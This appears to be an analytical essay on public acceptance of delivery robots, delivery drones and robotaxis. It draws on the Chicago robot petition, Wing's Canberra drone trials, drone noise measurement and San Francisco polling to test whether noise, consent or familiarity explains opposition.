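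For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), David Weinberg and colleagues watched delivery robots during a city trial in Pittsburgh and interviewed people on the street. The robots distracted or obstructed some pavement users, including children and dogs, and passers-by helped robots that got stuck. People who knew little about the robots made up stories to explain what they were for.

People can help a robot without approving of it. Axios reported that Chicagoans also freed robots from the snow, and that people regularly ask Serve to name one after a loved one. Thousands of their neighbours signed the petition that same winter. A company that takes such kindness as public consent may misjudge the next council vote.

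### Why the number of incidents gives no rate

Neither the more than 900 incident entries nor the handful of company-reported incidents shows how often robots cause trouble, because neither count is adjusted for how much the robots operate. An incident rate makes that adjustment, usually by dividing the number of incidents by the distance the robots travel, measured in robot-miles. If a fleet doubles in size and complaints also double, the increase doesn't show that the robots are behaving worse.

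Chicago has three figures that people might use, and each leaves out something essential.

| Figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 900 entries on the petition's form by February 2026 | Whatever signers chose to write, including worries about surveillance | Robot-miles, checks on the reports, and people who never saw the petition |
| "Just a handful" of incidents in nearly 30,000 miles in 2025 | Safety incidents that Coco and Serve reported to the city | Most obstructions and near misses |
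| One collision with a structure in more than a million miles | Coco's deliveries in all its cities | Other kinds of incident, and a separate figure for Chicago |

The incident rate can vary by a factor of 150 depending on which reports are counted. If "a handful" means six, the companies' figures give one incident per 5,000 miles. Counting every petition entry as a real incident within the same 30,000 miles gives one every 33 miles. This second figure is not a reliable estimate, because some entries were about other things and others came after the end of 2025.

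Company injury counts also have problems. The permits require Coco and Serve to report injuries, but people may not agree on what counts as one. A Lincoln Park man told the Chicago Tribune, in an article carried by Government Technology, that he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot. Serve said he walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim. The reports to the city also include incidents in which people seem to have attacked the robots.

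Coco's million miles are a better basis for estimating a collision rate, but one collision is too few to make the estimate precise. If such collisions occur at random, one in a million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate between about one in 180,000 miles and one in 40 million.

For most of these complaints, the number of pedestrians a robot meets is a better measure of exposure than the miles it travels, because it might pass 200 people on a mile of busy pavement at dinner time and five on the same mile at midnight. The robots' cameras already record much of what the city would need, including how many people each robot passes, how long it stands still and whether it is on a ramp or crossing. Records of remote operators' interventions would show near misses that nobody complained about. If the city had these figures for each ward and hour, it could compare the two fleets and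 see whether Serve's new software made any difference.

To answer its 2022 question, the city also needs to know how many car trips the robots replace. Kashani says every robot trip means one less by car. In WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026), Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, told opponents that without the robot, the burrito comes in a car or truck. That argument is serious because cars kill pedestrians, but a cyclist might have carried the same meal, or the customer might have walked to the restaurant or not ordered at all. The transport department told WBEZ that officials review monthly reports from both companies. In March 2026, Robertson was still asking the city to publish its safety and accessibility data.

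### A survey about a robot that wasn't moving

Unlike the complaints, a survey by Zeng, Fechner and colleagues in Germany and Japan included people with no particular grievance. They recruited 427 respondents through a commercial panel, social media and email, then excluded those who failed an attention check, leaving 176 in Germany and 169 in Japan. Each respondent read a description of meeting a cleaning robot about a metre long and high, and saw one picture of it.

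Acceptance was high in both countries, averaging 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Japanese respondents reported more fear and disgust and felt more threatened, which doesn't fit the popular idea that Japan is unusually fond of robots.

Zeng and colleagues then estimated which factors directly affected acceptance. Social norms were the only factor with a direct effect in both countries, and the effect was 0.24 in each. A person who scores one point higher on the questions about social norms is therefore about a quarter of a point more accepting, with the other factors held constant.

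| Direct effect on acceptance | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Usefulness | 0.25 | – |
| Interest | 0.25 | – |
| Anger | −0.18 | – |
| Trust | – | 0.31 |
| Surprise | – | 0.16 |
| Fear | – | −0.25 |

These estimates come from MultiGroup DirectLiNGAM, a method that puts the factors in causal order one at a time. It uses each factor in turn to predict all the others with a straight line, then checks whether the prediction errors are related to that factor. If they aren't, the factor probably comes earlier in the causal chain. The method puts the best candidate first, removes its influence from the data, and repeats the process until it has ordered every factor. It assumes the same order in both countries but allows the strength of each effect to differ.

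This works only if the relationships are linear, the random influences don't follow a bell curve, and no important common cause is missing from the questionnaire. The researchers also specified in advance that acceptance came last in the order, so the analysis could not have shown that liking a robot leads people to assume others like it too. That is a plausible alternative explanation of the 0.24, since people often overestimate how many others agree with them.

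The researchers repeated the analysis on 5,000 resamples of the data and reported an effect only if it appeared in more than half of them. They took the median of only the non-zero estimates, so an effect that was often zero looks stronger than it would with the zeros included. A blank in the table means the effect appeared in half of the resamples or fewer, so the factor may still have an influence in that country.

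The survey's biggest limitation for understanding reactions to delivery robots is that it used a still image, so respondents didn't see a robot stopping suddenly, failing to give way or blocking a ramp. The robot described in the survey had a top speed of 0.8 metres a second, below walking pace, whereas Coco's and Serve's can go nearly three times as fast. The survey's robot also cleaned the street, which benefits everyone who uses it. The survey gives some reason to think that neighbours' opinions matter, which would help explain how a petition spreads, but it provides no evidence about which behaviours put people off.

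### Where the robots stayed

Some places have accepted delivery robots more readily. Starship Technologies began running them in Milton Keynes, an English new town, in 2018, and they became a familiar part of life there, particularly during the pandemic, when many people wanted food delivered. American universities have also adopted them. In 2019, George Mason University in Virginia let students pay for robot deliveries from their meal plans. Most accounts of how much people like these services come from local news and the company, so they deserve some caution.

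One obvious difference is space. Milton Keynes has a large network of wide walking and cycling paths, mostly away from the main roads, and many campuses have wide paths too. A robot that pedestrians hardly notice on a wide path can force them into the road on a Chicago pavement with a bus shelter, a tree and café tables. This favours the explanation that people object to how the robots behave, but whether that behaviour causes trouble depends on the street.

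Any of several other differences could explain why campuses receive robots more warmly, even if the robots behave no better there. Many of the people who step round the robots also order from them, so much the same group gets the inconvenience and the benefits. A single institution admits the robots and can suspend them quickly, as the University of Pittsburgh did. Students have also chosen to be on campus, and most leave after a few years.

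Researchers could separate some of these causes by filming the same kind of robot on wide and narrow paths and counting how often people have to move. Steven Gehrke and colleagues developed part of this method on Northern Arizona University's campus in *Observed Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2023). They measured the time between one traveller leaving a spot and the next reaching it, where a shorter gap means a closer call. The camera also records uneventful meetings, so researchers can calculate what share of all meetings are close calls.

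In Chicago, Coco ran robots in two wards for most of a year before the campaign posted its first update in October 2025. By then, Serve had brought in 50 more robots across a much larger area. The number of robots, the area they covered and the way they worked all changed at once, since a person watches every Coco robot while Serve's mostly drive themselves. The timing suggests that the expansion set off the opposition, but it can't show whether people objected to how Serve's robots drove or to meeting robots more often.

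A better test may come from Culver City, near Los Angeles. *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (Culver City Crossroads, 2026) reports that the council approved a one-year pilot in August 2026 and that companies must finalise service agreements before they operate. In Glendale, also near Los Angeles, the council began asking who ran the robots only after they were common on its streets. If similar robots meet less opposition in Culver City, the reason may be that the companies needed the city's agreement before operating there.

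## Does quieter flight end opposition to delivery drones

Delivery drones allow a better test of the conduct explanation than delivery robots do, because people complain mainly about the drones' noise, which engineers can measure and reduce. If people object to the noise, opposition should fall when a company flies a quieter drone over the same houses just as often. No company has run quite that trial, but Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, introduced a quieter model in Canberra in 2019 after residents complained, and Amazon did the same in Texas in 2024.

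### The trial in Bonython

In July 2018 Wing began free drone deliveries of coffee, burritos and pharmacy goods to Bonython, a quiet suburb in the south of Canberra. Wing had 577 sign-ups and capped the number of testers at 164. Its drones took off from a site next to a dog training ground and within view of houses.

Carol Vincent, who ran the local Neighbourhood Watch, heard from worried residents before the flights began. She told the legislature of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains Canberra, that nobody in government could tell her when the trial would start or how long it would last (ACT Legislative Assembly, *Transcript of Evidence*, 2019). Wing had put a brochure through letterboxes, except those with a "no junk mail" sign. Vincent and a neighbour, Neville Sheather, helped set up Bonython Against Drones.

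Sheather said the group was not against drones in general. It had welcomed a much smaller, quieter one that the electricity company Evoenergy planned to use to inspect power lines. That fits the conduct explanation, although inspecting power lines also benefits the whole suburb, while a delivery benefits one household. In the same evidence, Sheather asked what right anyone had to test the drones' safety systems over residents' heads, an objection that quieter propellers would not resolve.

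The ACT Legislative Assembly ordered an inquiry in November 2018. The committee received 151 submissions and heard 26 witnesses (ACT Legislative Assembly, 2019). Wing's chief executive, James Burgess, told the committee that 91 per cent of the critical feedback Wing received was about noise. Wing had already slowed its drones, changed their routes and stopped flying on Sundays, and it was working on a quieter propeller. The committee concluded that noise was the "single biggest obstacle to community acceptance" of the service (quoted in ACT Legislative Assembly, 2021).

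The committee could do little about the noise itself, because the federal government controls Australian airspace. *Wings* (2019), a legal blog post, lists the committee's four recommendations: more information online, material for the privacy commissioner, a wildlife survey, and a part in a federal review of drone noise. None of them limited flights. The inquiry achieved more by writing to the minister to ask whether the federal infrastructure department's aircraft noise rules covered drones. The department had argued that they did not, and Ian McIntyre, a former aviation regulator, had argued that they did. After the letter, the department conceded that it had been wrong.

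By then Wing had left Bonython. The licence for its site was due to expire on 15 February 2019, and Wing had told the government it would not seek an extension, so residents' complaints were not clearly the reason it left. But Burgess said the complaints led Wing to choose Mitchell, an industrial area in the north of the city, for its permanent base.

### Four counts of opinion in one suburb

Wing and its opponents each claimed majority support in Bonython. Burgess reported feedback from 119 residents, 60 per cent of it positive. Sheather (2019), in *Inquiry into drone delivery systems in the ACT*, put opposition at 80 per cent. Mark Parton, a local member of the Assembly, knocked on doors for a day and published his results in Riotact's *Drones in Bonython*.

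| Count | Result | How people came to be in it |
|---|---|---|
| Wing's feedback | 119 residents: 60% positive, 40% critical | They contacted the company; some were customers |
| Petition to the Assembly | 1,024 signatures against the trial | Campaigners approached them |
| Campaigners' doorknock | About 80% opposed | Volunteers called while collecting signatures |
| Parton's doorknock | 46 residents: 28 opposed, 14 in favour, 4 indifferent | A politician called at their homes |

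Wing's positive responses came from about 71 people. Since 164 people were eligible for free deliveries, all of them could have been customers. A committee member asked Burgess for the split between customers and their neighbours, but he did not have it with him.

The campaigners reached far more homes, including those of people who would never have written to anybody. But people may agree with a neighbour who brings a petition to their door just to be polite, and Sheather did not say how many households the 80 per cent came from. We also don't know how many people were asked to sign the petition, and the minister who replied to it described the signers as residents of the territory, not of the suburb.

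Parton's count is the most believable of the four, partly because the result surprised him. He had signed up for the trial, liked it, and expected the opposition to fade once flights began, but he found 22 people strongly opposed and only six strongly in favour. Even if his 46 people were a perfect random sample, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so true opposition could be from 47 to 75 per cent. On that range, a majority probably opposed the trial, but the campaigners' figure of 80 per cent is doubtful.

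Parton also met neighbours whose experiences differed too much for an average to describe well. The people in one townhouse had never heard of the trial, while the woman next door believed the drones were destroying her life. None of the four counts established whether opponents would have accepted a quieter drone, which was what Wing most needed to know.

### What a decibel figure leaves out

Decibels measure the strength of a sound on a logarithmic scale. An increase of ten decibels means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. In the open, the level falls by about six decibels each time the distance from a small source doubles, so a reading means little unless the distance is also given.

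Wing measured its Bonython drone at 62 decibels from 25 metres and the new one at 55. The new drone therefore gave off about a fifth of the sound energy and would have sounded roughly 40 per cent quieter. Burgess said 25 metres was a typical distance to the yard next door. But a reader commenting on *Wing unveils quieter drone for its planned Gungahlin operations* (Bushnell, 2019) measured blocks in the new delivery area on a map and found that most houses stood about ten metres from a neighbour's driveway. At ten metres, the new drone would reach about 63 decibels, slightly more than the old one at 25 metres.

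Other measurements were higher than Wing's. The Canberra Times reported that the federal department measured the quieter drone at 69 decibels from 15 metres. Canberra's daytime limit for residential suburbs was 45, and Wing's own figure implies only about 59 at that distance. A spokeswoman said that 69 was the peak during a delivery, so the two tests may have measured different things. Bonython Against Drones' *Inquiry into drone delivery system in the ACT* gives 85 decibels from 35 metres for the old drone, 26 more than Wing's figure implies. That is a 400-fold difference in energy, and the reading is hard to believe without knowing how the group took it. Sheather mentioned a resident who had used a phone app.

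Regulators often use an average noise level, the steady level that would carry the same energy over a day as all the separate noises combined. If *n* identical flights each last *t* seconds at level *L*, their average level over *T* seconds is *L* + 10 log₁₀(*nt*/*T*).

Amazon's plans for College Station, a university town in Texas, show how this average can rise by a modest-looking amount when a household hears more than twice as many flights. The company wanted to go from 200 flights a day to 469. If each flight reaches 60 decibels at a particular house for 30 seconds, the 24-hour average rises from 48.4 decibels to 52.1. The increase is 10 log₁₀(469/200), or about 3.7 decibels, whatever level and duration one assumes.

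If 469 drones flew out and back on a shared route over 15 hours, one would pass a house on that route about every 58 seconds, according to DroneXL, a trade site that drew on reporting by WIRED. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on a day-night average of noise, which counts each flight between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. as ten. Amazon asked to fly from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., so each of its flights would have counted only once.

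A company can therefore make its drones quieter and still cancel the reduction in average noise by flying more. Wing could have flown five times as often with its new drone before average noise returned to its old level. DroneXL describes Amazon's newer model, the MK30, as making 40 per cent less noise, but does not say what the percentage measures. A 40 per cent cut in perceived loudness is about seven decibels, which outweighs the planned increase in flights, but a 40 per cent cut in sound energy is only about two decibels, and average noise would still have risen.

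### The quieter drone in north Canberra

Wing started delivering from Mitchell to the Gungahlin district in April 2019, and opposition there was milder. The federal department at first restricted the number of flights, then lifted the cap in 2020, citing reduced noise. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Additional Information* (2024) gives the annual number of noise complaints about Wing in the territory.

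| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

In Bonython, by comparison, some 48 residents had sent Wing critical feedback about a trial of about seven months. This comparison is the best evidence that a quieter drone reduces opposition, but it has serious gaps. The department does not give the number of flights, so nobody can calculate complaints per flight. The increase in 2022 came after Wing had announced a second, still quieter model for Gungahlin, which DroneDJ (2021) linked to complaints there. The low figures for 2023 and 2024 mean little because Wing ended deliveries in the city in 2023.

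Some complaints may be missing from the table. In a comment on the Gungahlin Community Council's website, one resident near Flemington Road described a high-pitched sound that "stabs my brain". The resident reported it to Access Canberra, the territory's complaints service, which closed the case because drones were a federal matter. The department's figures combine complaints to the minister, the department, Wing and local councils, and the department doesn't mention Access Canberra.

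Still, the council reported that most residents viewed the service positively. David Pollard, who led a residents' association in one of the new delivery suburbs, said the question he heard most was "when can I get deliveries", though he was a keen Wing customer and called his impression unscientific. He told the federal review, in *Noise Regulation Review for Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) and Specialised Aircraft*, that he thought people's willingness to put up with the noise depended on whether they felt they could have their opinion heard.

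Wing changed much more than the propeller. It moved its base away from houses and held more than 30 pop-up sessions where residents could question its staff, much as the operator in Christiansburg, Virginia, talked to residents before flying. The federal department capped flights and required Wing to hand over the feedback it received. The conduct and consent explanations both predict less opposition in Gungahlin after these changes, because residents got fewer surprises and more government oversight as well as a quieter drone.

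Wing's departure from Canberra doesn't settle the matter either. Australian Aviation reported that Jesse Suskin, Wing's head of government relations, said the company now preferred to fly from shopping centres and had no suitable one in Canberra. Wing later stopped delivering anywhere in Australia to concentrate on demand in the United States, according to *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations* (Nelson, 2026). A company has reason to give a commercial explanation for leaving a place where people complained, but this one is plausible because Wing left the rest of the country as well.

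### Amazon's MK30 in Texas and Michigan

When Amazon applied to expand in College Station, residents sent the FAA about 150 comments opposing the plan. Such applications usually attract fewer than three. The agency found the objections meritless or outside its remit, but Amazon still flew less often over the summer of 2024 and introduced the MK30 drone that November. After that, some residents could no longer hear the drones indoors with the windows shut.

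This was a promising result, but there was little time to see whether the new drone would win people over. In July, four months before it arrived, Amazon had promised to leave its site when the lease ran out in 2025. In January 2025 the company grounded its whole fleet for a software update. The promise to leave shows that opponents had influence over Amazon, but it doesn't show how they would have felt after a year of living with the MK30.

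Evidence from later protests elsewhere is less encouraging. *Amazon delivery drone noise sparks resident revolt in Texas* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that people in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, live near a large Amazon warehouse and are "bearing the brunt" of the company's expansion. One of them compared the sound to a beehive. *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones* (Rowe, 2026) reports that they also object to how low the drones fly and to the fact that no regulator has stepped in. Every flight begins and ends at the warehouse, so the people nearest to it hear drones serving the whole delivery area, even if they order few parcels themselves.

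Fewer drones fly over Auburn Hills, Michigan, where Mayor Eugene Hawkins III spoke of at least eight to ten a day passing over houses. Amazon says the sound lasts about 30 seconds per delivery. At that rate a household would hear drones for perhaps five minutes a day, and the average noise level would be very low. Yet the city had received a stream of complaints within two months. Residents' top concerns were noise, frequency and privacy, according to CBS News' *Complaints fester over Amazon drone delivery service in Auburn Hills, Michigan*. Amazon says the drones' cameras are for navigation, obstacle detection and safe delivery, but one resident who thought the noise "isn't too bad" said he still couldn't tell whether a drone was taking pictures of him. Another had got used to the drones and compared them to a passing delivery van.

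Osborne and Nagel (2026) reported in *‘Like a flying leaf blower’* that residents of nearby Hazel Park complained of a "flying leaf blower". People in College Station had used the same comparison for Amazon's older and louder model. These few quotations suggest that the MK30 is still loud enough to provoke complaints, but they can't show that the quieter model made no difference.

Amazon's MK30 is louder than its rivals partly because of how it delivers. It descends to about 13 feet to drop a parcel, while Wing's drone hovers at about 25 feet and lowers the parcel on a line. Zipline's drone stays about 300 feet up and sends down a small tethered carrier. Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* reports that FAA tests measured delivery noise from 50 feet at 88 decibels for Amazon, 84 for Wing and 79 for Zipline. If loudness decides acceptance, Zipline should attract the fewest complaints per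 thousand deliveries in otherwise similar suburbs. The companies have the delivery records needed to check this.

In Portland, Oregon, opposition began before Amazon had held its first planning meeting with the city. After residents sent a large number of emails, councillors voted 11–0 in October 2026 for a resolution requesting a moratorium on Amazon's drone facilities, and Amazon withdrew from the meeting (Quinn (2026), in *City council votes on drone moratorium request*). These residents may well have feared the noise they had heard about from Texas, but they were not reacting to their own experience of the drones.

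### Why Manna stopped flying in Dublin

Manna, an Irish company, had made 300,000 deliveries in Ireland when it halted its service there on 19 June 2026. Its opponents in the Dublin 15 district had complained mostly about noise. A member of their group, Drone Action D15, told The Irish Times (*‘Peace and quiet’*, 2026) that conversation was impossible while a drone hovered 15 metres up. The group's chair, Seamus Doyle, said the skies were busiest on fine weekends, when people most wanted to sit outside. Daily or yearly noise averages would not capture this either.

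Manna instead said it stopped because Ireland lacked a national framework, which had left the company dependent on local planning decisions, according to an RTÉ report quoted by WorldbyStorm (2026), in *Drone over*. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Three days earlier, Dún Laoghaire-Rathdown County Council had refused permission for a hub in Dundrum, chiefly because of noise (Deegan (2026), in *Planning permission refused for Manna Air delivery hub*). The council had received 216 public submissions, and found Manna's evidence on noise insufficient and its assessment of wildlife inadequate (Corry (2026), in *Bobby Healy’s Manna Drones refused permission for aerial delivery hub in Dundrum*). Other councils had refused to let the company keep hubs it was already using (Corry (2026), in *Manna blames planning system setbacks*).

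Residents' objections to the noise became a planning problem for Manna because Irish councils can refuse a hub, even though they don't control the airspace. Auburn Hills had no comparable power and could only pass complaints on to Amazon and the FAA. Whether a noisy drone service leaves may therefore depend as much on who has the power to refuse it as on how many people it annoys. Manna's €16.9 million loss in 2024 probably mattered too. Its founder, Bobby Healy, said the company would return once it had clarity on policy and planning (Walsh, 2026, *Drone delivery firm Manna to cease deliveries in Ireland*).

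### Why equally loud sounds annoy people differently

Acousticians distinguish a sound's level from the annoyance it causes, which they usually measure by asking people to rate it, often from 0 to 10. In 2017 Andrew Christian and Randolph Cabell of NASA played recordings of small drones and road vehicles to 38 people. A road vehicle had to be five to six decibels louder than a drone to annoy them as much.

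Sheather cited this study to the Canberra inquiry as proof that drone noise was the most annoying of all the noises tested. An early experiment with a few small drones, none of them Wing's, can't prove that, but later research supports the general finding. Beat Schäffer and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2021 and concluded that drones are substantially more annoying than road traffic or aircraft at the same noise level. They attributed this to pure tones and high-frequency noise. Wing therefore had reason to lower the pitch of its propellers as well as the volume. Burgess said the new drone was 10 to 12 decibels quieter in the high-pitched range that attracted the most attention.

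How much a drone annoys people also depends on how noisy the surroundings already are. In 2020 Antonio Torija, Zhengguang Li and Rod Self added the same drone noise to scenes from seven urban places. It made little difference to people's annoyance beside busy roads, but in places with less traffic it could raise annoyance from 2.3 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale. A drone that bothers few people above a main road may therefore be intolerable over a back garden in Bonython, and delivery drones have to fly to customers' homes. Moving the base to an industrial estate helps people who lived near the old site, but not those who live next door to customers.

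Listeners in a laboratory hear a drone for seconds or minutes and have no history with its owner, unlike people who live with the noise. In a 1988 review of research on community noise, the psychologist Soames Job found that exposure typically accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in individual reactions. People's sensitivity to noise and their attitude to its source also mattered. This may be why Parton found such different reactions in adjoining townhouses.

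In a 2007 experiment, Eveline Maris and colleagues exposed 117 people to aircraft noise while they worked. Some could first say which sound they would prefer to hear, while others had no say. At 70 decibels, those who had been consulted were less annoyed. The experiment used a short session and aircraft rather than drone noise, but it shows that a fair procedure can make the same noise less annoying.

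Bonython's residents had little reason to trust Wing. The company declined to publish the feedback and offered a summary instead. Residents learned only through freedom of information laws that the territory's own conservation experts had warned of a "significant impact" on birds, according to The Canberra Times. Many also saw little benefit in the flights. A Gungahlin resident who counted close to 20 drones on some days asked what it was all for, "a gelato?" The same sound might have annoyed the resident less if the drone had been carrying blood to a hospital. The evidence from Canberra can't confirm that, because nobody there flew a loud drone for a purpose everyone supported.

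### How much of acceptance quieter flight can explain

Noise is most drone opponents' main complaint, and making drones quieter very probably reduces opposition if the number of flights stays the same. Canberra's experience suggests this, as does that of the College Station residents who stopped hearing the drones indoors. But the 91 per cent in Wing's feedback doesn't measure how much opposition a silent drone would remove. Someone who complains about noise may also resent the cameras or the lack of warning, and may mention noise because that complaint is most likely to get a response.

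More flights can also easily cancel out the gains from quieter drones. Amazon plans to reach nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of 2026, a sixfold expansion, and people near its warehouses will hear the growth in traffic even if each drone is quieter. A promise about decibels per drone gives them little protection without a limit on the number of flights. The Canberra Times reported that the federal department at first allowed 40 flights a day in each Canberra suburb, but a suburb-wide cap doesn't stop most of the flights from passing over the same few houses.

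Wing could have tested how much the noise itself mattered. On 8 March 2019 it flew drones with the old and new propellers at its testing ground in Tuggeranong, the district that includes Bonython, so that the press could hear the difference. It could have asked Bonython's residents to listen without knowing which drone was which, and asked whether they would accept the quieter one over their homes. Residents who heard the improvement and still said no would have been objecting to something other than the old drone's noise.

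## Does opposition fade as people get used to the machines

San Francisco's robotaxis are the best case for the view that people come to accept whatever they see every day. In 2023 protesters disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Two years later, two-thirds of the city's voters supported letting the cars carry passengers, according to GrowSF, a local political group that supports the technology. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) argues that people are wary of new technology at first but soon accept it once it is familiar. Over the same two years, however, one of the two robotaxi companies collapsed, the other carried far more passengers, and a new mayor who liked the cars took office.

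### Three polls of San Francisco voters

GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support for allowing driverless passenger services rose from 44 to 67 per cent between two polls by the same firm, FM3, while opposition fell from 51 to 29 per cent. Strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 per cent. The polls' margins of error were 4.9 and 3.5 points, so the margin on the change between them is about six points, and the 23-point rise in support is much too large to be chance.

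GrowSF's enthusiasm is less of a problem when comparing the two years, because a slanted question would have raised support in both. But the group also decides which results to publish, and its main account of the first poll, *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023), doesn't include the driverless-car question.

The San Francisco Chronicle polled the city's registered voters in 2026, as Mass Transit reported, and asked something different.

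| Poll | Voters | Subject of the question | Favourable | In between | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrowSF, September 2023 | 458 | Allowing driverless passenger services | 44% | 6% | 51% |
| GrowSF, July 2025 | 802 | Allowing driverless passenger services | 67% | 4% | 29% |
| Chronicle, 2026 | 1,077 | Whether self-driving cars are "a good thing" | 42% | 39% mixed, 2% unsure | 18% |

These polls asked different questions, so the 25-point gap between them doesn't show that support has fallen since 2025. GrowSF asked whether to allow the cars and offered no middle answer, while the Chronicle asked for an overall judgement and let people say they had mixed feelings. A voter who thinks empty robotaxis clog the streets, but wouldn't ban them, counts as a supporter in GrowSF's poll and as "mixed" in the Chronicle's. If about two-thirds of the Chronicle's mixed group would allow the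 cars, its voters were just as supportive as GrowSF's. For the same reason, the lower unfavourable figure in 2026 doesn't show that opposition kept falling.

### What else changed between 2023 and 2025

In August 2023, shortly before GrowSF's first poll, a state commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, expand in San Francisco. City officials had repeatedly asked for a slower rollout, according to *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023), and the commission had heard six and a half hours of public comment. The city then asked the commission to suspend its decision. FM3 began interviewing for the poll about five weeks after the vote, so some of the opposition it recorded may have been anger that the state had overruled the city.

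The most notorious robotaxi crash happened on 2 October 2023, eleven days after FM3 finished. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging the severely injured woman about 20 feet. Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

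California suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October. Cruise's leaders and about a quarter of its staff lost their jobs, and General Motors later gave up on the robotaxi business. Cruise eventually admitted giving federal investigators a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

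The crash happened after the September 2023 poll, so it can't explain why support was so low then. It may well have pushed support lower that autumn, in which case the later recovery was larger than the two polls show. Cruise's exit is a more plausible cause of the recovery. GrowSF says incidents involving Cruise contributed to the early scepticism. When the company with the worst reputation leaves, the remaining cars drive better on average, and people may think better of driverless cars without having got used to them. A 2023 poll that asked about Cruise and Waymo separately would have helped to test this.

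Waymo's driving record also supports the conduct explanation, though less clearly. GrowSF cites research covering 56 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. A good record explains a change in opinion only if the driving improved between the polls or more people learned how good it was. Later research reported by Axios found that Waymo's safety advantage varied widely between cities. It was largest in Phoenix, with 76 per cent fewer crashes, and smallest in San Francisco, where the widely noted change in opinion took place, with 35 per cent fewer.

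The service also became useful to many more people. Many San Franciscans who had only encountered the cars on the street could now hail one. Across the United States, Waymo's trips rose from less than 1 million in 2023 to 4 million in 2024, according to Contrary Research.

When FM3 asked the 539 supporters in its 2025 poll for their reasons, 30 per cent said the cars were safer than human drivers and 16 per cent said they were safer than ride-hailing. Another 18 per cent called the service dependable or efficient, and 9 per cent mentioned convenience or availability. These answers suggest that safety and usefulness explain support better than familiarity does. But they don't rule out familiarity. People in mere-exposure experiments come to like things without knowing why, and few respondents would tell a pollster that they had stopped noticing the cars.

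Official attitudes had also changed. In 2025, Mayor Daniel Lurie used the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles To Market Street* to present robotaxis as part of downtown's recovery. The survey about cleaning robots in Germany and Japan suggested that people judge machines partly by what they think others approve of. If so, the mayor's welcome may have made some voters more favorable to robotaxis.

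A change in who answered the polls is the least likely cause of the rise in support. FM3 interviewed voters by telephone and online, in English and Chinese, in both years. Some opponents may have left the city and some supporters moved in, but even if supporters had replaced opponents making up a tenth of the electorate, support would have risen by only ten points.

### Cities with robotaxis and cities without

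People who live among robotaxis accept them more readily than people who don't, but familiarity may not be the reason. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, by Kothari, reports a January 2026 survey of more than 3,000 American consumers in which 52 per cent of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34 per cent elsewhere. Kothari calls this "a classic case of seeing is believing". But Waymo chooses where to operate and has reason to start in places with willing customers and permissive laws, so the gap might have existed before its cars arrived.

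National polls show how much opinion changes where there are few robotaxis to get used to. YouGov twice asked Americans the same question about their own city or town, eight months apart, and published the results in *Driverless Cars* (2025) and *Driverless Cars* (2026).

| Share of US adult citizens who | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support allowing driverless taxis in their city or town | 24% | 31% |
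| Oppose allowing them | 58% | 51% |
| Say driverless taxis already operate there | 12% | 19% |
| Would feel safe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars | 23% | 27% |

The seven-point rise in support is slightly more than chance would readily produce. Local exposure could account for all of it only if more than a third of the people who now have robotaxis in their town had switched to supporting them within eight months. More likely, some people came to support the cars without living near any, perhaps because of news coverage or friends' stories. A similar national shift may have contributed to San Francisco's change.

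The pedestrian figures in the table come closest to measuring bystanders' existence acceptance. They rose less than the others, by four points, which is within the margin of error. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* also found that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while their willingness to consider using it grew. A company that tracked only potential customers would have missed the worsening impression.

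More Americans have come to expect driverless cars, but trust in them has not grown. In Gallup polls reported by the Miami Herald, the share who expected the cars to be common soon rose from 19 per cent in 2018 to 31 per cent, while the share who considered them the safest option fell from 18 to 13 per cent.

Los Angeles challenges the familiarity explanation more directly, because Waymo's cars are a common sight there. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026. Only 9 per cent rated driverless cars safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, although the difference from Uber and Lyft could be due to chance. More people, 23 per cent, rated the cars safe from harassment or crime, second only to private vehicles. According to LAist, the researchers had not asked about driverless cars before, so trust may have been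 even lower before Waymo arrived.

### Riders are a self-selected group

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable riding in one than people who haven't. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 40 per cent of past riders said they would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

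These figures would look much the same if taking a ride changed nobody's mind, though it may well reassure people. Only 5 per cent of adults had taken a ride, and comfortable riders made up about 2 per cent of all adults. Altogether, 7 per cent of adults were very or extremely comfortable, so the comfortable riders could easily all be people who liked the idea from the start.

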